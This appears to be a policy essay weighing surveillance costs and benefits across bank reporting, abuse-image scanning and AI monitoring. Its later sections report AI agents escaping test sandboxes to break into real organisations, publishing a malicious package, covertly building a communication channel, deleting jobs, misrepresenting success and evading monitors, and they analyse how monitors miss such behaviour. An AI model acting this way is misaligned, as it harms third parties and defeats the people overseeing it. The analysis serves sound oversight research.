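*Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) gives the best-known estimate of the worldwide impact of anti-money-laundering systems on criminal finances: less than 0.1%. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the underlying figures. Authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

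Pol warns that the underlying data are poorly validated and that his findings cannot be definitive. CEPS, a European research institute, cites the police agency Europol's estimate that European authorities recover 1.1% of illicit assets, about eleven times the share Pol estimates. His conclusion that compliance costs far exceed recovered money would still hold at that rate, because 1.1% of the whole $3 trillion is $33 billion, a ninth of those costs.

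The cost figure is uncertain too. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 11 American banks in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). Their direct compliance costs in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million. These costs were around 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and under 1% at each of the three largest. Eleven banks cannot represent the whole industry. Also, on average 29% of their compliance costs went on checking customers' identities, and banks would presumably do some of that anyway to prevent fraud.

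More fundamentally, recovered money may be the wrong measure. Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, asks whether the controls are meant to fight laundering itself or the crimes that produce the money. If a bank's report helps convict a trafficker who has already spent his profits, the conviction is a benefit that the $3 billion doesn't include.

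Defenders of the system cite prosecution figures. According to the IRS (2026), the US tax agency, its criminal investigators searched the bank reports in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025. Over three years, cases using the reports had a 98% conviction rate and produced more than $450 million in forfeitures and nearly $500 million in restitution for victims. FinCEN says the FBI arrested 5,957 people linked to the reports in fiscal 2025. An article in The Conversation calls the global system a failed experiment but acknowledges that its alerts lead to arrests and seizures.

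These figures show that investigators use the reports a great deal, but not how much worse they would do without them. Nearly 89% of the tax agency's investigations had a report on the main subject, but an honest shopkeeper who regularly banks large amounts of cash will have reports too. Neither agency says what share of similar people who were never investigated had reports, or compares the 98% conviction rate with the rate in cases without reports.

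A better measure is the share of investigations that began with a report, which was 11.7% at the tax agency. (The Cato Institute attributes all of these investigations to suspicious activity reports, but about a tenth began with other filings, mainly cash reports.) At most 11.7% of cases exist only because of the reports, since investigators might have discovered some of them in other ways. Reports can still add evidence to the other 88%.

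Most individual reports probably contribute little. In the five FBI programmes that FinCEN lists, about 20,000 of the year's suspicious activity reports, or roughly 0.4% of the total, named a person under investigation. The share that proves useful must be higher, because other agencies use the reports and some become relevant years later. GAO has advised FinCEN to reduce the number of cash reports that nobody uses, for instance by raising the $10,000 threshold. Doubling the thresholds would have cut cash reports by 65% and suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018. Law enforcement agencies objected that they would lose intelligence, and the tax agency's typical case does involve cash reports of only around $12,000.

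Deterrence is the hardest benefit to assess. The head of the IRS investigators points out that criminals split up transactions to avoid detection. This shows that they know about the rules and work to evade them, which may make crime less profitable, but not that they commit fewer crimes.

The US government could have gathered better evidence by now on how useful bank reports are to investigators. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies largely do not collect data on how they use the reports or how the reports affect cases. FinCEN relies partly on surveys, and 91% of the users who answered in fiscal 2025 found the data valuable. But GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found response rates of only 2% to 10% in earlier surveys, and people who find the data useless may be less likely to respond. GAO also asked the Justice Department to lead work on government-wide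 data about the outcomes of investigations, but the task-force organisation developing a database for this closed in 2025.

FinCEN also runs some narrower schemes. Under one, it sends banks the names of people whom investigators already suspect, and the banks search their own records. In fiscal 2025 it asked about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses. Under another, victims of online fraud report a theft and FinCEN works with foreign authorities to stop the money. Together they froze $182 million of the $363 million reported that year and returned $95.5 million. This suggests that a good initial tip can be more useful than a very large number of reports, although the 50% frozen here is not directly comparable with 0.1% of all criminal funds, because a victim's complaint identifies both the crime and the payment.

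### Reports of child abuse images

Online services look for child sexual abuse images mainly by hash-matching, which means comparing digital fingerprints. American companies report what they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house that passes reports to police around the world. It received about 36 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Several reports can concern the same incident, so neither total is a count of offenders or children. Part of the fall came from a new practice of combining such reports.

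Image surveillance has a much clearer target than the other programmes. A payment may be innocent or criminal depending on its purpose, but possessing an abuse image is usually a crime in itself. Yet many reports turn out not to involve a crime where the user lives. Germany's federal police received about 206,000 reports from the American centre in 2024 and judged just under half of them not criminally relevant. Swiss federal police have put the share of non-criminal reports at around 80%.

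These shares are not the matching software's false positive rate, because the software may correctly identify a picture that is legal in Germany. Companies' rules and American law differ from German law. Services also use classifiers, which make more mistakes than fingerprint matching, to find images that nobody has catalogued. Why a legal picture was reported makes little difference to the person reported, because a stranger has still looked at a private picture and the police have a file on it.

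The benefits can be very large. In the early 2020s, British police reported roughly 800 arrests and 1,200 children protected each month, from work that relied heavily on companies' reports. A report about an old image may lead police to someone who is abusing a child now, so counting only the images would understate the benefit. But the police totals also include undercover work and other investigations, and they do not show how many of the children police would have reached without scanning.

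At the end of 2020, a change in EU privacy law led Facebook to stop scanning private messages there for several months, and the American centre's reports concerning the EU fell by 58% in 18 weeks. This near-experiment is good evidence that the scanning produced most of the reports. But to estimate D, somebody would have had to follow the missing reports through to arrests and rescued children, and compare them with cases from other sources.

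### What carries over to AI

| | Phone records | Bank reports | Abuse images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Extremely low, with few terrorism suspects among many millions of callers | Unknown, since nobody knows how many payments are criminal | Low among all files, but with millions of reports a year |
| Clarity of the target | Poor, because a call shows contact and not intent | Poor, because the purpose of a payment is often hidden | Good for known images, weaker for new ones |
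| Review capacity | Analysts searched from approved numbers | Investigators mostly search for people they already suspect | Police have to assess large numbers of individual reports |
| Measured added detection | Yes, case by case | No | Only the effect on the number of reports |

Scanning chatbot conversations for planned violence resembles bank reporting more than image matching, because dangerous users are rare and the same sentence may come from an attacker, a novelist or a frightened relative. Matching against a list of known files cannot show which of them wrote it. Fingerprint matching should work well on chatbot conversations only where the target is an exact item, such as a known piece of malicious code.

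AI companies could also face the same incentives as banks. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, and a bank that fears a penalty for missing a crime has good reason to report when in doubt. A law that fined AI companies for failing to report dangerous users, but never for reporting harmless ones, would probably have the same effect. Police would then receive more reports but might not find more dangerous people.

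AI agents differ from all these targets in ways that favour monitoring. A transcript can show what an agent did and sometimes why, whereas a phone record shows only that two numbers were connected. A company can stop an agent before its next action, which raises A, the share of harm that a warning can still prevent. The company can also measure its detection rate by planting transcripts of staged misbehaviour among real ones, which the NSA could hardly do with terrorist plots.

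AI companies could easily use the phone board's method. For every serious incident that a monitor catches, the company could record whether it would have found the incident in time through a user's complaint, an ordinary security log or a random sample. If the answer is nearly always yes after a few years, storing and scanning everything should be hard to defend.

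## Monitoring AI agents inside the companies that build them

AI companies use agents for much of their own work, including writing code, running experiments and testing new models. An internal agent may have access to source code and computing clusters, so sabotage or a serious mistake could do far more damage there than in an ordinary chat. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how they monitor these agents. In summer 2026, both disclosed that agents being tested had broken into other organisations' systems. Their accounts make it possible to assess what the monitoring had added, as the American review board did for phone records.

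### From an agent's action to a human decision

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make a set of tests run faster. The agent reads files and runs commands for an hour, and its software stores the transcript. A monitoring program then checks the transcript for signs that the agent did something the engineer did not want or the company forbids, such as switching off a security check. If it flags the session, a second program may dismiss the flag as an obvious false alarm. Otherwise a staff member reads the transcript and judges whether the behaviour is concerning. Someone then decides how to respond, for example by closing the case, correcting the agent's instructions or shutting down every agent that runs on the same model.

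Most of this monitoring is offline, meaning that it reviews agents' actions after they happen. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers this approach. Offline monitoring does not slow the agents down, but some warnings come too late to undo the harm. A company can still reverse a change to its own code the next morning, but it can't take back a password that an agent has posted on a public website.

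A monitoring system can miss a harmful session at any stage, so its overall detection rate is the product of the rates at each stage. Suppose a monitor reads half of all agent activity and flags 90% of the harmful sessions it reads. If the second program keeps 80% of those and reviewers recognise 90% of the harmful sessions that reach them, the company finds about 32% of all harmful sessions. Judging the system by the monitor's 90% alone would overstate its detection rate almost threefold.

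Few cases reach a person. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog ai.rud.is' reading of a company document, puts the number at about 50 a week for Anthropic.

### OpenAI's first five months

In March 2026 OpenAI gave an early account of its system for monitoring internal coding agents. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), the monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most capable models, and checked both the agents' tool use and their visible reasoning. In five months it processed tens of millions of coding sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. OpenAI also said that the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and had flagged every case that employees reported on their own.

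If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the monitor raised one moderate alert for every 20,000 sessions, or about 46 a week. A small team could read that many. The figures do not show how many harmful sessions the monitor missed.

GovAI argues that a monitor's agreement with employees' reports is weak evidence of its detection rate, because employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour. For example, if employees report only the 10 obvious cases among 100 harmful sessions, a monitor that flags those 10 and 20 of the subtle ones has caught every reported case but only 30% of the total. With so few reports, the estimate would be imprecise even if employees came across cases at random. A monitor that caught all 10 could still have a true detection rate as low as about 74%.

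How much can be inferred from the absence of top-level alerts also depends on the detection rate. If the monitor catches every session that warrants such an alert, finding none in 20 million sessions suggests that they occur less than once in about 7 million. If it catches a tenth of them, the true rate could be ten times as high.

Outside evidence suggests that misbehaviour is much more common than OpenAI's alerts indicate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitors in around 2% of them. Severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewer had approved their work, were about as common. At that rate, 20 million sessions would contain about 400,000 cases of each behaviour, compared with OpenAI's 1,000 alerts. The two sets of sessions involved different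 agents, OpenAI's agents may behave better than most, and the researchers and OpenAI may have meant different things by "severe" and "moderate". These differences could explain the gap, but so could a monitor that missed nearly every case, and nobody outside the company can tell which without knowing the monitor's detection rate.

To estimate that rate, both OpenAI and Anthropic use synthetic attacks, the staged transcripts mentioned earlier. However, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts and not how many get past the later filters to a human reviewer. GovAI recommends that companies:

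- report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
- report what fraction of synthetic attacks the pipeline sends to human review;
- report what fraction of those the reviewers then escalate;
- report the time between an attack and its detection;
- make the synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they are meant to stand for.

With the first three figures, an outsider could do the multiplication above for a real company. The time lag affects A, the share of harm that people can still avert. The last recommendation is the hardest to follow, because nobody has a collection of real sabotage attempts to copy. The list omits the false positive rate and the number of staff sessions that people read. Both are needed to judge the burden on employees.

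One objection to publishing detailed coverage figures is that they could show a malicious employee, or a model later trained on the published text, where the gaps are. Anthropic gave a similar reason for leaving specific weaknesses of its monitoring out of its public report, according to ai.rud.is. That seems a reasonable basis for withholding a description of how to switch a monitor off, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold an overall detection rate. A company could also give the sensitive details to an outside assessor.

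### Anthropic's search for break-ins

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its past cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents. In these evaluations, a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them.

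The company scanned 141,006 evaluation runs and found that six of them, in three separate incidents, had ended in break-ins to real organisations:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further in.
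- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

The scan had missed a fourth incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation due to investigate the incidents. Anthropic then found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January.

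The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training sessions and evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

| Stage | Transcripts or runs examined | Result | Ratio |
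|---|---|---|---|
| Search in July | 141,006 | 6 runs with break-ins | 1 in about 23,500 |
| Wider search, initial scan | About 481 million | 9.2 million sent on | 1 in about 52 |
| Wider search, review by Claude | 9.2 million | 7 runs with break-ins, all already known | 1 in about 1.3 million |
| Wider search overall | About 481 million | The same 7 runs | 1 in about 69 million |

The July search found three of the four known incidents. This does not establish a 75% detection rate, because the search did not include the transcripts needed to find the fourth incident, and the total excludes any incidents that both searches missed.

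The wider search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts but detected nothing new. This gives some reassurance that the problem was confined to a few badly configured exercises, but only for harm that involved the internet, since the initial scan looked for little else. The reassurance also depends on one Claude model's judgement of what other Claude models did, and related models may miss the same things.

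The earliest of the three incidents found in July had gone unnoticed since April, and the fourth went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations in the July report, and neither had detected the activity. Once Anthropic's staff started looking, they identified all three incidents within a day. The transcripts had contained the evidence all along, but staff had no reason to read them until another company's announcement gave them one.

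The searches let the victims replace stolen passwords and repair the weaknesses, but came far too late to stop the malicious package, which was online for less than an hour.

The transcripts were also hard to interpret once found. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' own conduct, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless, and that it should not have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a flagged session could easily make the same mistake.

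### Which monitors would have caught them

Anthropic later ran several of its monitors over the transcripts of the first three incidents.

| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New real-time monitor for escapes from test environments | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Classifiers that stop the public from using Claude for hacking | Caught | Caught | Caught |
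| "Auto mode", which blocks dangerous actions by coding agents | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% | Blocked 7% |
| Offline monitor of transcripts | Probably missed, with about 1% of actions flagged | Caught, with about 50% flagged | Caught, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

The perfect scores in the top two rows are less impressive than they look. Anthropic built the real-time monitor after the incidents, to catch this kind of behaviour, and has published no false positive rate for it. The instructions for the exercise would have been enough to trigger the hacking classifiers, which would have ended each session before the model had done anything wrong. Anthropic therefore does not use them in such evaluations.

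The offline monitor's results are more informative because Anthropic had designed it for a broader purpose. It missed the most serious of the three incidents because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, it flagged about half the actions. With the internal research model, by contrast, the actions alone looked like a normal exercise, and the reasoning revealed the harm. Two monitors, one that reads the reasoning and one that doesn't, would probably catch more than either alone, but they would also raise more false alarms.

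### Gaps in coverage

At the time of the incidents, Anthropic mostly did not run even the offline monitor over complete evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that, except in some high-risk cases, the company reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. The blog ai.rud.is lists the sampling rates for internal use. One monitor covered all the reasoning from common types of agent. Another covered 25% of the more consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other traffic in which a model used tools. According to the blog, the summer's hacking incidents all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

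Sampling 0.2% of actions can still be enough to detect harm in a long session, but a weak monitor would probably miss it. If the sampling picks individual actions at random, the monitor would read about four actions in a harmful run of 2,000. A monitor that flags half of the harmful actions it reads would have a 94% chance of flagging at least one. At the 1% flag rate for Mythos 5, the chance falls to about 4%.

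Some activity was not monitored. ai.rud.is describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company did not log, gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. The company discovered the problem only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this without a record. Even if a log would not have prevented the deletion, it would have helped the company determine whether it was an accident or sabotage.

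The largest gap involved people as well as agents. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors exchanged messages with Claude models to produce training feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any of these roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so no dangerous request could reach a reviewer.

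Anthropic had kept the transcripts, and it later used a model to review every message the contractors sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from other deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Little or no harm therefore seems to have occurred, but for eleven months avoiding it had depended on luck. Anthropic had also published a risk assessment in February 2026 without noticing the gap, and it now thinks other undiscovered gaps of this kind are more likely than it had assumed.

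This problem would have been hard to spot in a monitoring report, because a channel with no logging produces no alerts, just like a channel where nothing goes wrong. Companies could easily check for unlogged channels by sending a harmless test message through every channel each week and confirming that it raises a flag.

### Warnings that people did not act on

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is a different kind of failure, because staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. According to the company's technical report of 26 August, summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access but could use an internal service to download software. They turned this service into a message board for exchanging notes, and later into a route to the internet.

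| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were probing the network. The staff on call advised that it did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After the service crashed, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
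| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident |
| 19–20 July | A further alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and it informed Hugging Face |

The break-in came about 46 days after the first observation, 14 days after the June alert and 6 days after OpenAI discovered the takeover of the service. In terms of the formula, OpenAI had already detected the problem while nearly all the harm was still avoidable. But the information did not reach people who both understood it and could stop the tests. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not know in early July how significant the agents' messages were. A more sensitive monitor would have helped only if someone had responded differently to its alerts.

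The incident also shows the limits of the 99.9% coverage that OpenAI had reported in March, which referred to coding sessions. The company's monitoring of visible reasoning had concentrated on those sessions, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in research evaluations. GovAI asks for separate figures for each type of deployment because a company can truthfully report almost complete coverage of one activity while monitoring very little of a more dangerous one.

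OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to the training and evaluation of its frontier models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. For the most severe alerts, the system pages someone at any hour, and the team should pause the activity unless it can show within half an hour that the alert is false, whereas in June the test continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. The company says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. Like Anthropic's tests, this judgement concerns an attack the company had already studied.

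A monitor's effectiveness also depends on whether people act on its warnings. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms, so the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. When most flags are false, reviewers come to expect false alarms, so a monitor's low precision can reduce the whole system's detection rate.

A British case went better. In late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing models that it had deliberately given internet access, and some took unauthorised actions against real targets. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a security alert about an unusual network connection led the institute to end the tests within about an hour.

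An AI monitor reading transcripts did not give the first warning in any of these cases. OpenAI's alerts in June and July came from ordinary security tools, as did the institute's. Anthropic learned of the deleted jobs from the damage, and of its break-ins from a search prompted by a competitor's disclosure. Transcript monitoring may still be useful, because in most of these places it was not running or read only a sample. But companies know much more about how it performs on past incidents than about what it has caught in time. Ordinary network alerts also expose far less of what employees write, so companies need to show what transcript monitoring adds to them.

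### Whether detection will decline

Monitors have so far benefited from models' visible reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

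One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives the institute's figures for mathematics problems. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

Models have also become better at controlling the reasoning they do write. In March 2026, Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* described a study by OpenAI and several universities that asked 13 models to alter their visible reasoning. They succeeded at most about 15% of the time. OpenAI later repeated this type of test on newer models. For reasoning of moderate length, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports success rates of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. These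 tests measure how well models can alter their reasoning when instructed to, not how often they hide it in normal work.

The institute also had models try to escape simulated test environments while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. 凤凰网 adds that a newer, unnamed model scored 32% on the same measure, and that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

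Giving a monitor more information can make it miss more violations. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research in which monitoring could fail when the reasoning was the main clue. In a British simulation described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), one OpenAI model monitoring another missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it could also read the full reasoning. The number of cases and the cause are unknown. Other experiments have found that reading the reasoning improves detection, so companies need to measure the effect for each combination of model and monitor.

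A company's own statistics would look better if its monitor caught a smaller share of misbehaviour. Financial Express reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced roughly half as many serious flags as its predecessor. The newer model may well have behaved better, but if it also became harder to monitor, some of the fall could come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer recognised. Planting synthetic attacks can help separate the two explanations, provided that staff write new ones for each model.

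Newer models seem to misbehave less in some respects. In Anthropic's simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. If models become both safer and harder to read, incidents would be less likely in any given year and monitoring would add less to the chance of detecting one, so it would prevent less harm than it does now. The remaining incidents would also be harder to discover. It would then make sense to spend relatively more on measures that don't depend on what a model writes, such as sealed test environments, narrow permissions and alerts on network traffic.

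### What it costs

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the cost of its internal monitoring, so outsiders can't calculate the net benefit. Human review is probably a small part of the cost. If each case took an hour, Anthropic's 50 cases a week would occupy little more than one full-time employee. Computing is likely to cost more. If reviewing a transcript costs between $0.10 and $1, the second stage of Anthropic's wider search cost between about $1 million and $9 million. These prices per transcript are assumptions, and some of the sessions were very long, so they may have cost more to review.

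The largest drawback of monitoring may be that it interrupts work. Under OpenAI's new rule, a false alarm that staff can't resolve in half an hour halts an experiment. This gives researchers a reason to want fewer alerts, and is another reason to measure the false positive rate. But failing to detect problems early also interrupts work. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training exercises for several weeks.

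As a rough guide, if the whole system cost $10 million a year and the other figures matched the earlier example of full scanning, it would break even if the yearly chance of a $1 billion incident were about 6.7%. The break-ins of 2026 show that agents can cause incidents at leading companies more than once in a year, though nobody has estimated the damage and it was probably far below $1 billion. The case for monitoring therefore depends mostly on whether later incidents will be much worse. Spending this much to guard against that possibility seems reasonable, given how much the agents at OpenAI achieved in a few days without anyone's permission.

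### Whether less privacy is at stake

Internal monitoring generally costs less privacy than scanning the public's conversations, but how much less depends on whose words are in the transcript.

In most evaluations and training sessions, a program sets the task and no person takes part, so a company can read every line without learning anything about an employee or customer. The break-ins happened in this setting, and full monitoring is easiest to justify here. But when an agent breaks into a real company, its transcript may contain that company's passwords and its customers' data. Reviewers should then treat the transcript as stolen property and restrict it much more tightly than an ordinary test record.

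Staff coding sessions are more personal. But a company has far fewer employees than a chatbot has users, its employees work on its own systems, and it can tell them clearly what it monitors. At about 50 cases a week, reviewers would read some 2,600 a year, compared with the 900,000 false flags in the earlier chatbot example. However, employees can't easily take their work elsewhere, and the company that reads their sessions also decides their pay and promotion. A transcript can show how slowly someone works or what they think of a manager, and it could contain a draft complaint about the company's safety practices.

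Nobody needs that information to find out whether an agent misbehaved. A company could have the monitor report the agent's actions first, and reveal the employee's messages only if the reviewer needs them to understand the case. It could also keep the reviewers separate from the employee's managers and bar the use of transcripts in performance reviews. Complete monitoring of agents that can reach sensitive systems seems justified with limits like these. If a company didn't adopt them, staff would have good reason to move their work to unmonitored tools, which would create the kind of gap that hid the deleted jobs.

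Of the people who work for AI developers, contractors are the most like the general public. Anthropic had 50,000 of them, vetted by outside firms, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. They also had access to models without the usual biological safeguards, which is a strong reason to monitor them. In the later review, software scanned every message but staff opened only 92 transcripts, which was fairly restrained for a review of that size.

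## Scanning users' conversations and reporting people to the police

A company can tell its staff exactly what it monitors, but it is much harder to make sure that hundreds of millions of chatbot users know who may read their messages. A few of those users are visited by police after their conversations are flagged. Two companies' decisions about whether to report a user caused public disputes in 2026. OpenAI did not report a user who went on to kill eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Anthropic did report a woman in Florida, who told investigators that she had been using its chatbot as a diary.

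### What can follow a flag

The mildest response is for the model to refuse to help, which exposes nobody. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* explains that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who want to hurt themselves to real-world help, but sends conversations about plans to harm others to human reviewers.

OpenAI announced some intermediate steps on 30 October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. Since July, OpenAI has also notified parents with a linked account if it closes their teenager's account over violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). But in October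 the non-profit Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's version for teenagers often alerted parents late, or not at all, about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

At Anthropic, as at OpenAI, a person decides whether to contact the police. Anthropic's software looks for threatening phrases and content, and the more severe cases go to human reviewers, according to an arrest report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*.

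Anthropic's published rules contain two different standards for disclosure. Its privacy policy allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to a person or property, but its report on government requests describes emergency disclosures as covering only danger of death or serious physical injury. A user who read both could not tell whether Anthropic would report a threat to burn down an empty building.

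### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 Jesse Van Rootselaar spent several days describing scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged the messages, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some urged management to tell the Canadian authorities, according to the Wall Street Journal's reporting, summarised in 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026). Management closed the account and did not contact the police. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *OpenAI sperrte Konto der Kanada-Verdächtigen acht Monate vor Amoklauf* reports that OpenAI later explained it had found no credible or imminent planning.

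British Columbia's government is suing OpenAI. It alleges that the reviewers who examined the chats judged the user a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that OpenAI's leadership overruled them (Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* summarises the complaint). No court has yet tested this allegation.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. About 25 other people were wounded. The next day OpenAI officials met a representative of the province to discuss opening a Canadian office. The provincial government says the officials did not mention at the meeting that they had potential evidence about the shooting, and that OpenAI asked for a police contact a day later. These details come from Global News' *OpenAI’s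 handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*.

| Stage | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scan | Flagged the account in June 2025 | A warning about eight months before the attack |
| Human review | About a dozen staff discussed the case | Some saw a risk of real violence |
| Decision on the police | Management judged the case to be below its threshold | No report |
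| Ban | Closed the account | The user went on using ChatGPT through a second account |

The scan worked. The main failure was in escalation, so more scanning of the same kind would not have fixed it. A second failure did involve detection, as OpenAI banned a user for violent content and then let her back in. According to the complaint, the company held a name, email address, internet addresses and approximate location for both accounts. To recognise banned users by such details, a company would have to keep the details after a ban and compare them with those of new customers. That would reduce privacy, but much less than reading more conversations would.

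OpenAI judged that the danger was not imminent, which was literally correct, because nearly eight months passed before the attack. This suggests that the rule was at fault as well as the people who applied it. A threat becomes easier to recognise as the attack approaches, but the police then have less time to respond. In the earlier formula, a test of imminence raises precision but lowers A, the share of the harm that people can still avert.

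In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter regretting that the company had not alerted the police. The same month, OpenAI published the more flexible criteria described earlier, which still included the word "imminent".

### What a report could have changed

British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit, described in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." Local officers of the RCMP, Canada's national police force, already knew the attacker. They had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and at one point temporarily removed guns from it.

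This history supports both sides. Until the attack, nobody had both her messages to ChatGPT and the police's knowledge of her past. With a warning from OpenAI, the police could have combined the two, and would have found it easier than OpenAI did to tell her apart from someone writing fiction. But the police had already taken the most obvious protective step, and the attack happened anyway. A call in June 2025 would have helped only if it had led them to do more, such as removing guns again or arranging a psychiatric assessment. Whether they would have had legal grounds for either depends on what she wrote and what weapons she could reach at the time.

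So the call might have prevented the attack, but nobody can say how likely that was. Judging the decision by this case alone is also misleading, because any rule would have to cover everyone whose messages looked as worrying as hers did in June 2025, including those who never hurt anybody.

Suppose that a report gives the police a 10% chance of stopping an attack that would kill eight people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, preventing the attack is worth $80 million. The table uses two possible costs for a mistaken report. The lower is the $2,000 assumed earlier for a mistaken police visit. The higher is $12,000, which adds a one-in-ten chance that the report leads to a wrongful arrest that does $100,000 of damage.

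| Reported users who would otherwise attack | Reports needed to prevent one attack | Cost at $2,000 each | Cost at $12,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 5,000 | $10 million | $60 million |
| 1 in 5,000 | 50,000 | $100 million | $600 million |

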